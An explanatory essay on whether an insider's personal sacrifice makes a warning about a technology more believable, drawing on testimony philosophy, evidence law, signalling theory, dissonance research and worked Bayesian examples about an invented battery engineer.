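# Personal sacrifice as evidence in insiders' warnings about technology

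## What is a costly warning, and what would its cost tell a listener?

Warnings about a technology often come from insiders, people whose work gives them access to facts about a technology or firm that outsiders lack. A chemist at a tobacco company or a researcher at an artificial intelligence laboratory, for example, sees test results and internal memos that customers, journalists and regulators do not. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to somebody who can act on it, such as a manager or a newspaper. The best-known academic definition, by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, covers "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under an employer's control. Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell adopt it in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, a study of what whistleblowers lose. Some warnings about technology do not quite fit this definition, because a product can be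 dangerous even if nobody has broken a rule.

In this report, a costly warning is one whose speaker loses, or knowingly risks losing, something of value by giving it. Some insiders resign, are dismissed, or find that nobody in their field will hire them again. Listeners often take such a loss as a reason to believe the warning, because they think nobody would throw away a career for a lie. They may well be right that the speaker isn't lying, but the speaker could still be honestly mistaken about whether the technology is dangerous.

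### Sincerity and competence

An outsider cannot rerun an insider's tests or sit in on the meetings, and so has little to go on except the insider's word. If the outsider could rerun the tests, the insider's sacrifices would hardly matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks why a hearer should take anyone's word, given that speakers can lie, deceive, make mistakes or express themselves badly.

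Philosophers usually sort these dangers into insincerity and incompetence. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) counts a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement when the statement is sincere, meaning that the speaker believes it, and the speaker is competent on that point, meaning that if he or she sincerely asserted it, it would be true.

Suppose a dairy worker tells customers that last week's milk never went through the pasteuriser. His warning could be false for two different reasons, and the customers would hear the same words in both cases. He may sincerely believe it because he misread a gauge, which is a failure of competence. Or he may be competent enough to know that the milk is fine but lie to hurt the foreman, in which case his sincerity has failed.

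Fricker treats competence as all or nothing. For warnings, it is more useful to treat it as a matter of degree, meaning how strongly the speaker tends to believe the claim when it is true and not to believe it when it is false. Both tendencies matter. A worker who thinks every batch is contaminated will never miss a bad one, but his warnings don't help a listener tell which batches are bad.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that the major problem with what other people tell us is honesty, because others are in general mistaken no more often than we are, but their interests seldom match ours exactly. That seems right for most everyday talk but fits a warning about a new technology much less well, and Fricker's account explains why. People are nearly always right about everyday matters, such as what is on the table or what they had for breakfast, so a listener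 may presume competence unless something looks odd. On many other subjects, including whether a new chemical, aircraft or computer program will hurt people, speakers are often wrong, and the listener needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances before believing even a sincere statement.

Fricker and Sperber's group also differ on how easily a listener can spot a liar. Fricker thinks that few people are expert at pretence and that insincerity very often shows in the speaker's manner, whereas honest error does not. Sperber and colleagues, drawing on a large body of experiments, report that people are bad at detecting lies from behaviour, even when they have training and even when the liars are three years old. The experiments seem the better guide. If so, a steady voice and an earnest face are poor grounds for trusting an insider, and a listener has reason to look for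 something harder to fake, such as a lost salary.

### What courts infer from a loss

Lawyers have long made this inference, within careful limits. American courts generally exclude hearsay, roughly a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 804* of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception, when the speaker is unavailable to testify, for a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial, property or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they "believed it to be true". The rule thus treats the speaker's loss as evidence of belief. If a party offers the statement in a criminal case because it exposes the speaker to prosecution, the rule also requires corroborating circumstances.

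In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of a confession gains credibility because the speaker incriminates himself. A deputy sheriff had stopped Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rental car. Harris confessed to carrying the drugs and said that they belonged to Fredel Williamson. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so a federal agent recounted the confession. Justice O'Connor listed four ways such a statement can mislead: the speaker may be lying, may have misperceived, may misremember, or may have been misunderstood. She wrote that people, "even reasonable people who are not especially honest", tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. This tendency addresses the worry about lying but does little to guard against misperception or bad memory.

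The justices also held that only the remarks that damage the speaker gain credibility from doing so. Harris's admissions about himself did not make what he said about other people more credible. O'Connor observed that mixing damaging truths with falsehoods is a very effective way to lie, and Harris had invented part of his first account, the story of a Cuban supplier's note and a delivery to a dumpster.

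An insider's case is more complicated than Harris's, because the penalty is usually for going public rather than for any one statement. An employee who resigns over a hidden test result may, in the same interview, speculate about the chief executive's motives and predict the collapse of the industry. A listener can reasonably ask which of these statements the employee would have given up the job to make, since the others added nothing to the penalty.

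### Kinds of cost

How much a listener can infer about sincerity depends on the loss as the speaker foresaw it, which may be quite unlike the loss that followed. A chosen cost is one that the speaker accepted knowingly. An imposed cost is one that other people inflicted and that the speaker may not have seen coming. LLRX's *Whistleblowers Are the Conscience of Society* (2023) describes many whistleblowers as loyal members of their organisations who trusted the formal procedures, expected the problem to be fixed, and never anticipated hostility. Someone who expects thanks and gets dismissed has suffered as badly as someone who saw the dismissal coming. But the suffering is much weaker evidence of belief, since a liar who expected thanks might have walked into the same trap. (The loyal employee is probably sincere all the same. The reason for thinking so is the loyalty, and the dismissal adds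 little.)

An imposed cost can become a chosen one if the speaker carries on. Of the 92 whistleblowers whom Kenny and colleagues surveyed, 90 percent had tried to raise their concerns more than twice, and 87 percent had taken them to more than one recipient. Any of them who tried again after a first reprisal knew the consequences of speaking up.

An employee who resigns is sure to lose their salary, while one who speaks up and keeps the job takes a risk, whose size depends on the probability of a loss as well as the damage it would do. Kenny's group put the average total cost to their respondents at £216,987, or £483,654 among those whose income had fallen, and 40 percent of respondents had spent more than 1,000 hours on their disclosures. The researchers surveyed only whistleblowers who had left their roles as a result of speaking up, and initially found them through advocacy groups. They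 suspect that such well-connected people had it easier than most whistleblowers who leave their roles, and that the true costs are therefore higher. Because everyone surveyed had already left, the survey cannot show how likely the loss was beforehand. If an employee had put the chance of losing £217,000 at one in five, a made-up probability, the expected loss would have been about £43,000.

Listeners tend to see only the outcome. Of five employees who take that gamble, four on average keep their jobs and have no sacrifice to point to, yet all five made the same choice and gave the same evidence of sincerity. A listener who counts only visible losses will give the fifth employee too much credit and the other four too little.

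The gross cost of a warning is everything the speaker loses by giving it. The net cost is that loss minus whatever the speaker gains, such as money, fame, standing or relief of conscience, and it can be negative. Money is the easiest gain to count. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* explains that under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, people who report financial fraud in the United States can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the authorities collect in enforcement actions above $1 million. If the authorities collected just over $1 million, the reward would be about $100,000 to $300,000. The top of that range is close to the average loss in Kenny's survey ($284,585), and the bottom is well below it. If they collected $50 million, the reward would be at least $5 million, which is more than most careers are worth.

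The value of attention to a whistleblower is harder to measure. C. Fred Alford, who wrote *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power*, told Maryland Today about a retreat where whistleblowers were very disappointed when a news crew failed to turn up. Some of his research subjects refused to sign the usual confidentiality agreement because they wanted their stories out. Alford's explanation is that publicity shields whistleblowers from further retaliation, so some of what looks like a gain is a way of limiting their losses.

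Harris gave up less by confessing than it first appears, and confessing may have been his best remaining option. Four justices in *Williamson*, in an opinion by Justice Ginsburg, would have excluded every word of his confession. The police had caught him with the cocaine, so admitting to it did him little further harm, and blaming a bigger figure might have earned him a shorter sentence.

Relief of conscience also counts among the speaker's gains, but unlike a bounty or a book deal, only a speaker who believes the warning can get it. It therefore gives liars no extra reason to warn. Economists' signalling models are about such differences in incentives between honest and dishonest senders.

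### Four kinds of claim

Sincerity is worth more for some statements than for others. An invented case, which will also serve for the calculations later on, makes this easier to see. An engineer at a battery maker resigns and announces that the company's new cell will catch fire in ordinary use. A reporter asks her to explain. She might say any of these things:

- On the ninth of March she watched one of the cells burst into flames on a test bench.
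- Here is the laboratory's log of that month's tests.
- The separator, the thin sheet that keeps the cell's two electrodes apart, is too flimsy to be safe.
- Once the cells are on sale, they will burn in people's homes.

The insider reports a fact she witnessed, hands over a document, gives her judgement that something is dangerous, and finally makes a forecast.

Fricker allows a listener to presume competence about events like the burning cell. The engineer was there, it was recent, and flames are hard to mistake. Her statement is almost certainly true unless she is lying, so a listener who becomes sure of her sincerity can be nearly sure of the fire. The listener still needs to separate what she saw from what she inferred. Whately (1836), in *Elements of Rhetoric*, warned that people mix inferences into their descriptions without noticing, and compared witnesses of one event to men looking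 at the same page when some cannot read and others do not know the language. "A cell caught fire" is an observation, but adding "by itself" introduces a theory about the cause, which would be wrong if a technician had overcharged the cell.

The log depends least on her character, because other people can check whether it is genuine. A genuine log is equally informative whether the employee who leaks it is vindictive or selfless. Her honesty still matters, because she may have left out forty other logs in which nothing burned. The log's accuracy also depends on whoever filled it in.

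When the engineer says the separator is "too flimsy to be safe", her competence matters as much as her honesty. Whately held that we judge testimony about facts chiefly by the witness's honesty and means of information, but that for opinions the ability to judge counts equally. Much earlier, Aristotle wrote in the *Rhetoric* that witnesses who will be punished if their evidence proves false are good witnesses to whether a thing happened, but not to whether it was just or unjust, useful or harmful. For those questions he preferred the opinion of detached persons. The engineer has training that a detached person may lack, which counts in her favour, but she may also have spent a year arguing with her managers about the separator. Her judgement also depends on how many fires per million cells she is prepared to accept, so a colleague with the same data could honestly disagree.

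The forecast is about something nobody has seen. It could be wrong because the fault is rarer than she thinks, because the factory's cells differ from the prototypes, or because customers put less strain on them than the bench tests did. It could even be wrong because the company listened to her and thickened the separator. Establishing her sincerity rules out lying but none of these possibilities, which are the main ways the forecast could be false.

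Her public claim, that the cell will catch fire in ordinary use, is both a judgement and a forecast. For the calculation, the claim counts as true if the cells have a fault that will make an unacceptable number of them ignite when customers charge and use them as directed, and false otherwise. Her cost is chosen and certain, because she knew she would be giving up her salary. Her net cost is less clear, because a rival firm might hire her or a publisher might approach her.

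A listener then has four possibilities to weigh. The engineer may believe the claim and be right, or believe it and be wrong. She may not believe it and be inventing the danger out of spite. Or she may be making it up and happen to be right, an odd case that Fricker mentions in passing. To judge from the resignation whether the battery is dangerous, the listener needs to know how much more likely an engineer would be to resign over the claim if she believed it than if she did not, and how often engineers in her position come to believe such a thing about a sound cell.

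## When does a cost make a speaker more believable?

Suppose the battery engineer posts her warning anonymously, keeps her job and faces no penalty if it turns out to be false. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up the same amount, usually nothing, whether it is true or false. A colleague who knew the battery was safe but wanted to hurt the company could post the same words with as little risk, so a listener who knows nothing else about the author learns very little from them.

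Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. An engineer who quietly tells her sister not to buy the battery gives up nothing, yet her sister has good reason to believe her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a message can convey when interests only partly match. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its own behaviour, the sender reports only a rough range, and communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

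In a simple example, a regulator must choose how strictly to treat the battery, on a scale from 0 to 100, and wants the strictness to match the danger. All levels of danger are equally likely. The engineer knows the true level but is more cautious, so she always wants a response 10 points stricter. If the regulator believed her figures, she would add 10 to each. Expecting this, the regulator would subtract 10, so she would add 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

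However, she can be believed if she says only whether the danger is below or above 30. The regulator then responds with the middle of the range she reports, which is 15 or 65. If the danger is really 25, she wants a response of 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If it is 35, she wants 45, which is closer to 65, so she again has no reason to lie. With a 10-point difference in preferences, she can't credibly be more precise than this. If she wanted a response 25 or more points stricter, the regulator could learn nothing from any message she sent without a sacrifice. The colleague with a grudge is an even worse case, because he wants the harshest response however safe the battery is.

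### Spence's job applicants

Any job applicant can claim to be a good worker. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could tell applicants apart when they look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Most insiders who warn about a technology do so only once, so they can't build that reputation either.

In Spence's example, an employer faces two groups of workers, one whose work is worth 1 and another whose work is worth 2. The employer can't tell which group an applicant belongs to, but can see how much education each applicant has. Education here doesn't make anyone better at the job. An amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers only *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money.

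Suppose the employer guesses that anyone with at least *y\** of education is a good worker, and pays 2 to those who have it and 1 to everyone else. Nobody will get more than *y\** or stop partway, because the extra education would earn nothing. Each worker therefore compares *y\** with no education at all:

- A less productive worker ends up with 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, so he stays away if *y\** is more than 1.
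- A more productive worker ends up with 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, so she gets it if *y\** is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. The employer's guess comes true, so the employer has no reason to change it.

Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the educated workers poorer, but Spence writes that such increases "improve the quality of the sorting not one bit". The sorting depends on education costing productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice. Spence also describes an equilibrium in which all workers get educated because the employer would think badly of anyone who didn't, so the employer can't tell from a diploma who is productive.

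### The engineer's price

The battery engineer and her colleague with a grudge would lose about the same salary by going public, but they would get different things in return. Suppose the engineer would give up at most $300,000 to warn the public. She believes the cells will burn people's homes, and she would find it hard to live with having kept quiet. Her colleague doesn't believe it, but would pay up to $100,000 for the pleasure of damaging the company.

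If going public costs $50,000, both of them will do it. If it costs $200,000, only she will, because by her own reckoning she comes out $100,000 ahead, while he would be $100,000 behind. If it costs $350,000, neither will. So only the believer, not the liar, will accept a loss between $100,000 and $300,000. A listener who knew these figures would learn no more from a loss of $290,000 than from one of $110,000. Real listeners don't know them, so a larger loss does give them some extra reassurance that the speaker gave up more than a grudge was worth.

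Spence points out that a signal can fail to separate sincere speakers from insincere ones if it comes only in fixed amounts, and an engineer can only resign or stay. An engineer close to retirement might lose only $50,000 by resigning, a loss her spiteful colleague would also accept. One in mid-career might lose $500,000, more than even a sincere person in this example would accept. The silence of well-paid insiders is therefore poor evidence that they think the product is safe.

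A third employee doesn't believe the battery is dangerous either, but he loves attention and values the fame of a public warning at $400,000. If speaking up costs $200,000, he and the sincere engineer both do it, and listeners can't tell them apart. Raising the cost doesn't help, because she would stop speaking up before he would. Between $300,000 and $400,000, only he is still willing to speak, so the person making the largest sacrifice in the example is lying.

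How much this matters depends on how many such people there are. Suppose a company employs ten believers, ten people with grudges and one fame-seeker, all with the values above. If speaking out costs $200,000, the believers and the fame-seeker do it, so ten of the eleven warnings are sincere. If it costs $350,000, the only warning is the fame-seeker's lie.

### Peacocks and handicaps

Biologists have long argued about whether cost is what makes a signal honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that features such as the peacock's train are handicaps, which prove a male's quality to females by reducing his chances of survival. He later made this a general principle, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". People reason in much the same way when they believe a whistleblower because the warning ruined him.

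Many biologists rejected the idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of it. In Grafen's model, males choose how much to display, and each increase harms a weak male more than a strong one. Females can then judge a male's quality from his display. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and the handicap principle became the standard explanation of honest signals.

Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen misread his own result. Strong males in the model do bear a cost for their displays, but they are honest because a weak male would lose more than he gained by copying them. Selection favours males who display efficiently, not wastefully. Penn and Számadó also draw on later theoretical work which finds that a cost to honest senders is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, and that a difference in benefits can keep signals honest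 just as a difference in costs can. The engineer and her spiteful colleague face the same cost but differ in how they would benefit.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived a general formula for the costs compatible with honest signalling. An honest signal can have any cost, including zero, and sending it can even benefit the sender directly. The trade-off between cost and benefit must make honesty the best choice for each kind of sender.

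A warning can likewise be credible when an honest speaker sacrifices nothing by giving it. Suppose another engineer keeps her job and swears, under penalty of perjury, that a cell burned on the ninth of March, and names two people who saw it. She may lose nothing if this is true, but if it is false, she risks prosecution as soon as somebody questions the witnesses. Her statement could be better evidence of sincerity than a resignation, if a fame-seeker would also have been willing to resign.

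### A test with students

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the two accounts on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer secretly made half of the senders "high-quality" and half "low-quality". Each sender showed one of two symbols to a receiver, who then gave or refused a prize. The prize was worth 1,200 Hungarian forints to every sender, but receivers earned 1,200 only by rewarding a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the students kept changing roles.

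The researchers varied the price that high-quality senders paid for the stronger symbol. Some paid 100 forints, some paid nothing, and some received 100 forints for using it. The researchers also varied the price difference between the two symbols. In some games both symbols cost the same, in others the stronger one cost everybody 1,500 forints more, and in the rest it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more. It makes sense to pay an extra 200 forints for a chance at 1,200, but not an extra 1,500. If Zahavi was right, honesty should have depended on the price that high-quality senders paid. If the critics were right, it should have appeared wherever the stronger symbol was a bad bargain only for low-quality senders.

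| Games in which | Honest signals | Receivers' decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| high-quality senders received 100 forints | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| high-quality senders paid nothing | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| high-quality senders paid 100 forints | 60% | 57% | 52% |
| the stronger symbol was no dearer | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| it was 1,500 dearer for everybody | 56% | 51% | 52% |
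| it was much dearer for low-quality senders only | 71% | 66% | 58% |

The price that high-quality senders paid had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. The trade-off had a large effect, and receivers did better than chance only when the trade-off differed between the two kinds of sender.

The result favours the critics, one of whom helped run the experiment, but it is a weaker test of Zahavi's idea than it looks because the prices ranged only from minus 100 to plus 100 forints. That is at most a twelfth of the prize, so the students never faced anything like the loss of a career. The critics have a stronger argument in Spence's algebra, where a cost that everybody would accept, or that nobody would, can't distinguish one person from another.

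The sorting was also far from complete, even when the trade-off favoured honesty. In the last rounds, more than 90 percent of low-quality senders used the weaker symbol, but only about 65 percent of high-quality senders used the stronger one. Számadó and colleagues suggest that the students may have needed more time to learn the game.

Partial honesty may be normal. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a game in which a needy or healthy child can signal need to a parent at a cost. When the cost is too low to keep healthy children honest, the game can settle into a mixture in which some healthy children signal anyway and parents only sometimes respond. When children could choose between a high-cost and a low-cost signal, the simulated populations were far more likely to evolve this mixture than fully honest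 use of the high-cost signal. The simulations modeled evolution, not workplaces, but the mixture resembles a world in which most costly warnings are sincere, a few are not, and listeners are right to keep some doubt.

A listener can start with the size of the insider's loss, but it is more useful to ask who else would have accepted the same loss. Losing $200,000 is good evidence of sincerity if the only people at the company with a reason to lie have mild grudges, but much weaker evidence if several of them badly want to be on television.

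### Estimating the net cost

One way to answer is to imagine someone with the insider's job, savings and contacts who does not believe the warning, and to estimate what giving it would have cost him. The estimate should leave out relief of conscience, because he would not feel any. Including it would make the net cost negative for everyone who knowingly chose to speak. An engineer who gives up $200,000 to do something worth $300,000 to her is better off by her own standards, which is why she does it. The estimate should include any gains that a liar could also get. Spence makes a similar adjustment for education, and says that other returns, such as status, should be added to the wage.

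Suppose the engineers earn $150,000 a year and anyone who goes public needs eighteen months to find an equally good job. The gross cost is then $225,000. A one-in-three chance that a rival battery maker hires the speaker at once reduces the expected loss by $75,000, and a one-in-ten chance of a $200,000 book deal reduces it by another $20,000. The net cost is $130,000, which is more than the colleague with the grudge would accept. If the chance of the rival's offer were one in two, the net cost would be $92,500, and he would go public.

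These invented figures are more precise than a real listener's could be, but they show how much depends on the speaker's prospects. A listener can often find out whether the insider had another job lined up, or sold a book within months. Neither a job offer nor a dismissal that came as a surprise should count, because Spence's sorting depends on the price that people see before they decide. (A financial award that is paid only if investigators confirm the charge is less of a problem, since a liar has less hope of collecting it.)

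A financial sacrifice of a given size is weaker evidence of sincerity when the speaker is rich. A net loss of $130,000 would be a disaster for somebody with $200,000 in savings, but somebody with $20 million would hardly notice it and might well give up that much to pursue a grudge. An AI researcher who forfeits $1 million in equity may have $10 million left. But a rich speaker also has less reason to lie for a book advance, so wealth doesn't make the speaker more suspect.

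Fame is harder to value than money, but a speaker's conduct gives some indication of how much it matters to him. An insider who reports to a regulator in confidence and loses her job anyway has gained no public attention, and someone seeking fame would have had no reason to do what she did.

Approval within a movement can be as valuable as fame and is easier for outsiders to miss. If all the engineer's friends campaign against the battery industry, they will admire her for resigning and may find her a job, but they may stop inviting her to dinner if she stays. Her resignation could then be like the diploma that every worker gets because the employer thinks badly of those without one. She may well believe the warning, as most of her friends presumably do, but a doubter in the same circle would have felt the same pressure to resign.

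### Belief that hardens after a sacrifice

So far the speaker's belief has come before the sacrifice. But the sacrifice could also strengthen the belief, if people who have given something up become more convinced that it was worth it. Psychologists call this effort justification.

Aronson and Mills ran the original experiment, reported in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). They recruited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex and assigned them at random to three conditions. Some had to read twelve obscene words and two vivid sexual passages aloud to the experimenter before joining. Others read five milder words, and the rest read nothing. All then listened to a recording of the group, in which three students mumbled and contradicted themselves about the sexual behaviour of lower animals. The researchers had made the recording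 as dull as possible. The women rated the discussion and its participants on 17 scales of 0 to 15. The average total was 195 after the severe initiation, 171 after the mild one and 167 after none.

Aronson and Mills explained the result with cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people find it uncomfortable to hold clashing beliefs and change one of them to relieve the discomfort. A woman who had embarrassed herself to join a boring group could feel better by deciding that the group was interesting. Aronson and Mills used random assignment to rule out the simpler explanation that people who put up with a harsh initiation were keener on the group to begin with. In Spence's terms, this is the sorting that makes a sacrifice informative. Nobody assigns real whistleblowers their sacrifices at random, so a listener can't easily tell how much of a whistleblower's conviction came before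 the loss and how much came after.

Later studies have had mixed results. Kamau's *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?* (2012) repeated the experiment with 70 participants and found that a severe initiation produced no more identification with the group than a mild one. *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), by Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas, followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's induction and found little support for the idea that hazing increases solidarity. Cimino told The Daily Texan (*Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*, 2022) that harsher treatment went with slightly more solidarity, but that how much fun the recruits had mattered far more.

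Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, tested another classic prediction of cognitive dissonance theory, that people who freely choose to write an essay against their own opinion will shift towards the essay's position more than people who have little choice. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, report that 39 laboratories recruited 4,898 participants and found no significant difference between the two groups. The experiment involved no suffering, so it does not directly refute Aronson and Mills, but it weakens the theory behind their explanation.

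*Does effort increase or decrease reward valuation?* (2024) reports that people valued a reward more after high effort when they felt in control, and less when they did not. If whistleblowers are similar, their beliefs would harden most after a sacrifice they chose, which is also the kind that gives the best evidence of sincerity. A listener should take seriously the possibility that a particular whistleblower's belief has hardened, but not assume that it has.

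An insider whose belief has hardened is still sincere but less competent, because she may go on believing that the battery is dangerous after new tests have shown that it is safe. Her resignation can't have affected what she wrote before it, so her emails to her managers from that spring are a better guide to what she concluded from the burning cell than an interview she gives two years later.

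## If the speaker is sincere, how much likelier is the warning to be true?

By now a listener might be nearly certain that the battery engineer believes her warning. Her belief is stronger evidence about the cells if she is competent to judge them.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 3 percent of engineers would resign over a dangerous cell and 1 percent over a sound one. A resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Under the odds form of Bayes's theorem, the listener multiplies her starting odds by this ratio. If one new cell design in ten is dangerous, the starting odds of danger are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 percent.

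For a warning, the ratio depends on four chances:

- *a*, that the engineer believes in the danger if it is real
- *b*, that she believes in it if it is not real
- *s*, that she speaks if she believes
- *q*, that she speaks if she does not believe

If the danger is real, she can come to give the warning in two ways. She may believe it and speak, which has probability *s* × *a*, or disbelieve it and speak anyway, which has probability *q* × (1 − *a*). The same two routes exist if the cell is safe, with *b* in place of *a*. Dividing one total by the other gives the ratio:

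likelihood ratio = [*sa* + *q*(1 − *a*)] / [*sb* + *q*(1 − *b*)]

Her competence is in *a* and *b*, and the cost of speaking affects only *s* and *q*.

### The ceiling

Suppose that engineers at her level recognise 80 percent of dangerous cells but also wrongly judge 20 percent of safe ones to be dangerous, so *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2. Suppose also that the starting probability of danger is 10 percent. All these figures are invented.

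If an insider can warn the public anonymously and lose nothing by it, perhaps half of those who believe the cell is dangerous would do so, as would a quarter of those who don't, out of spite or boredom. The chance of a warning is 0.45 if the cell is dangerous and 0.30 if it is safe. A warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the cell is dangerous, and it raises the probability of danger from 10 percent to 14 percent.

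Now suppose that she would lose her job for speaking, and that only one believer in ten and one non-believer in five hundred would still give the warning. The chance of a warning falls to 0.0804 if the danger is real and 0.0216 if it is not. The ratio rises to 3.7, and the probability of danger becomes 29 percent.

On these figures, 95 percent of warnings that involve a personal sacrifice come from people who believe them, compared with 41 percent of those that don't. Yet even when an engineer makes a sacrifice to warn about a cell, the cell is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. Of 1,000 new designs, 100 are dangerous, and engineers believe that 80 of these are dangerous. They also believe that 180 of the 900 safe designs are dangerous. So even if a listener knew for certain that an engineer believed her warning, it would be true only 80 times in 260, or 31 percent of the time.

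No sacrifice can take the listener past that figure. If non-believers never speak, *q* is zero, *s* cancels out, and the ratio is *a*/*b*, which here is 4. An engineer who gave up her house and pension as well as her job could add at most two percentage points to the 29 percent.

Better judgement raises the ceiling. If engineers condemned only 4 percent of sound cells, perhaps because they repeated every test, *a*/*b* would be 20.

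| | Engineers condemn 20% of sound cells | Engineers condemn 4% of sound cells |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking is free | 14% | 16% |
| Speaking costs a job | 29% | 60% |
| Only believers ever speak | 31% | 69% |

A speaker's good judgement adds little to a warning's credibility when anyone can speak without sacrifice, because too many speakers are lying. Once speaking requires a large sacrifice, good judgement adds far more than any further sacrifice could. After an engineer resigns at great personal loss, a listener should therefore spend less time asking what else the engineer gave up and more time finding out whether anyone repeated the test.

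The ceiling also depends on which of her statements the listener is judging. For her report that she watched a cell burn, *b* might be one in a thousand, which would put the ceiling at 800. For her forecast about people's homes, *b* could easily be 0.2 or higher.

### One resignation among a thousand employees

The calculation so far applies to an engineer the listener already had in mind before she acted. Listeners usually hear of an engineer because she resigned, and this changes the result a lot if many other people could have resigned instead.

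Suppose 1,000 employees have equally good information about the cell and make up their minds separately. Each is a better judge than before, with an 80 percent chance of recognising a real danger and only a 2 percent chance of seeing one that isn't there. One in ten of those who believe there is a danger resigns, and nobody else does. If a listener picked one employee at random and that person then resigned, the ratio would be 40 and the probability of danger 82 percent.

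But if the cell is safe, about 20 of the 1,000 will wrongly think it dangerous, and on average two of those will resign. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 86 percent. If the cell is dangerous, somebody is practically certain to resign. The news that "an employee has resigned over safety" is therefore only 1.16 times as likely if the danger is real, and it raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 percent to 11 percent. This holds even if the employee who resigned is sincere, well informed and usually right, because a company this size will probably have an employee like that who resigns over a safe cell.

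The number of resignations is much more informative. About two employees would resign if the cell were safe, and about 80 if it were dangerous. Each resignation multiplies the odds of danger by 40, but each colleague who stays lowers them slightly, because 92 percent would stay if the cell were dangerous and 99.8 percent if it were safe. With 1,000 employees these small reductions add up, so on these assumptions 21 or fewer resignations would be evidence that the cell is safe.

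That conclusion would be absurd for most companies because it rests on such strong assumptions. The first to fail is the assumption of equal access. Perhaps only five people work in the test laboratory and the other 995 know nothing about the cell, so their silence isn't evidence about the danger. The chance that at least one of the five resigns is 34 percent if the danger is real and 1 percent if it isn't. One resignation from the laboratory then raises the probability of danger to 79 percent.

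The price of speaking matters here too. If only one believer in a thousand would resign, a single resignation anywhere in the company has a 55 percent chance of happening when the cell is dangerous and a 2 percent chance when it is safe. The probability of danger is then 76 percent. A heavy cost thins out the honest false alarms along with the lies, so a lone speaker becomes more informative and the silence of the rest becomes less so. (It can't take the ratio above 40, which is still the ceiling.)

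Many resignations are weaker evidence when the employees' beliefs share a source. Suppose all 1,000 employees rely on one test report, which convinces either everybody or nobody. It convinces them 80 percent of the time if the cell is dangerous and 2 percent of the time if it is safe. In either case, about 100 of them resign if convinced. A hundred resignations are then 40 times as likely if the cell is dangerous as if it is safe, the same ratio as for one resignation by an employee the listener picked in advance. If the employees had judged separately, a hundred resignations would have left no doubt that the cell was dangerous. A listener who sees many names on a warning, such as the open letter that AI company employees published in 2026, needs to know how many separate grounds the signers had.

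### The unilateralist's curse

A similar problem arises whenever any one of several people can act for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members each want only the common good, and in which any member can take a step that greatly affects the others. If they all act on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. The reason resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

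An employee who resigns over a battery that is actually safe is like a bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the item's value. She has the most alarming reading of the evidence, or close to it, and one such reading is enough to produce a headline, even if her intentions are good.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. An engineer who followed it would ask why colleagues with the same data were not alarmed. That seems sensible, and a warning from someone who had asked this would deserve more trust. But her colleagues may be quiet because they need their salaries, and if she takes their silence for disagreement, a real danger could go unreported. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that Bostrom's group concede that history does not support their principle.

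Once the engineer has spoken, the listener can allow for the curse by asking how many people knew what she knew and what they did about it. He doesn't need to decide whether she was right to act alone.

### Martyrs as witnesses

People argued about sacrifice as evidence long before whistleblowers existed, mostly when discussing the early Christians. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who helped found probability theory, wrote that he believed only histories whose witnesses would let themselves be killed. He also saw that the apostles could have been wrong either because they were lying or because they had been deceived. He argued against the possibility that they were lying by saying that a plot among twelve men could not have lasted. Bribes, prison and torture would have tempted all of them to confess, and a single confession would have exposed the rest.

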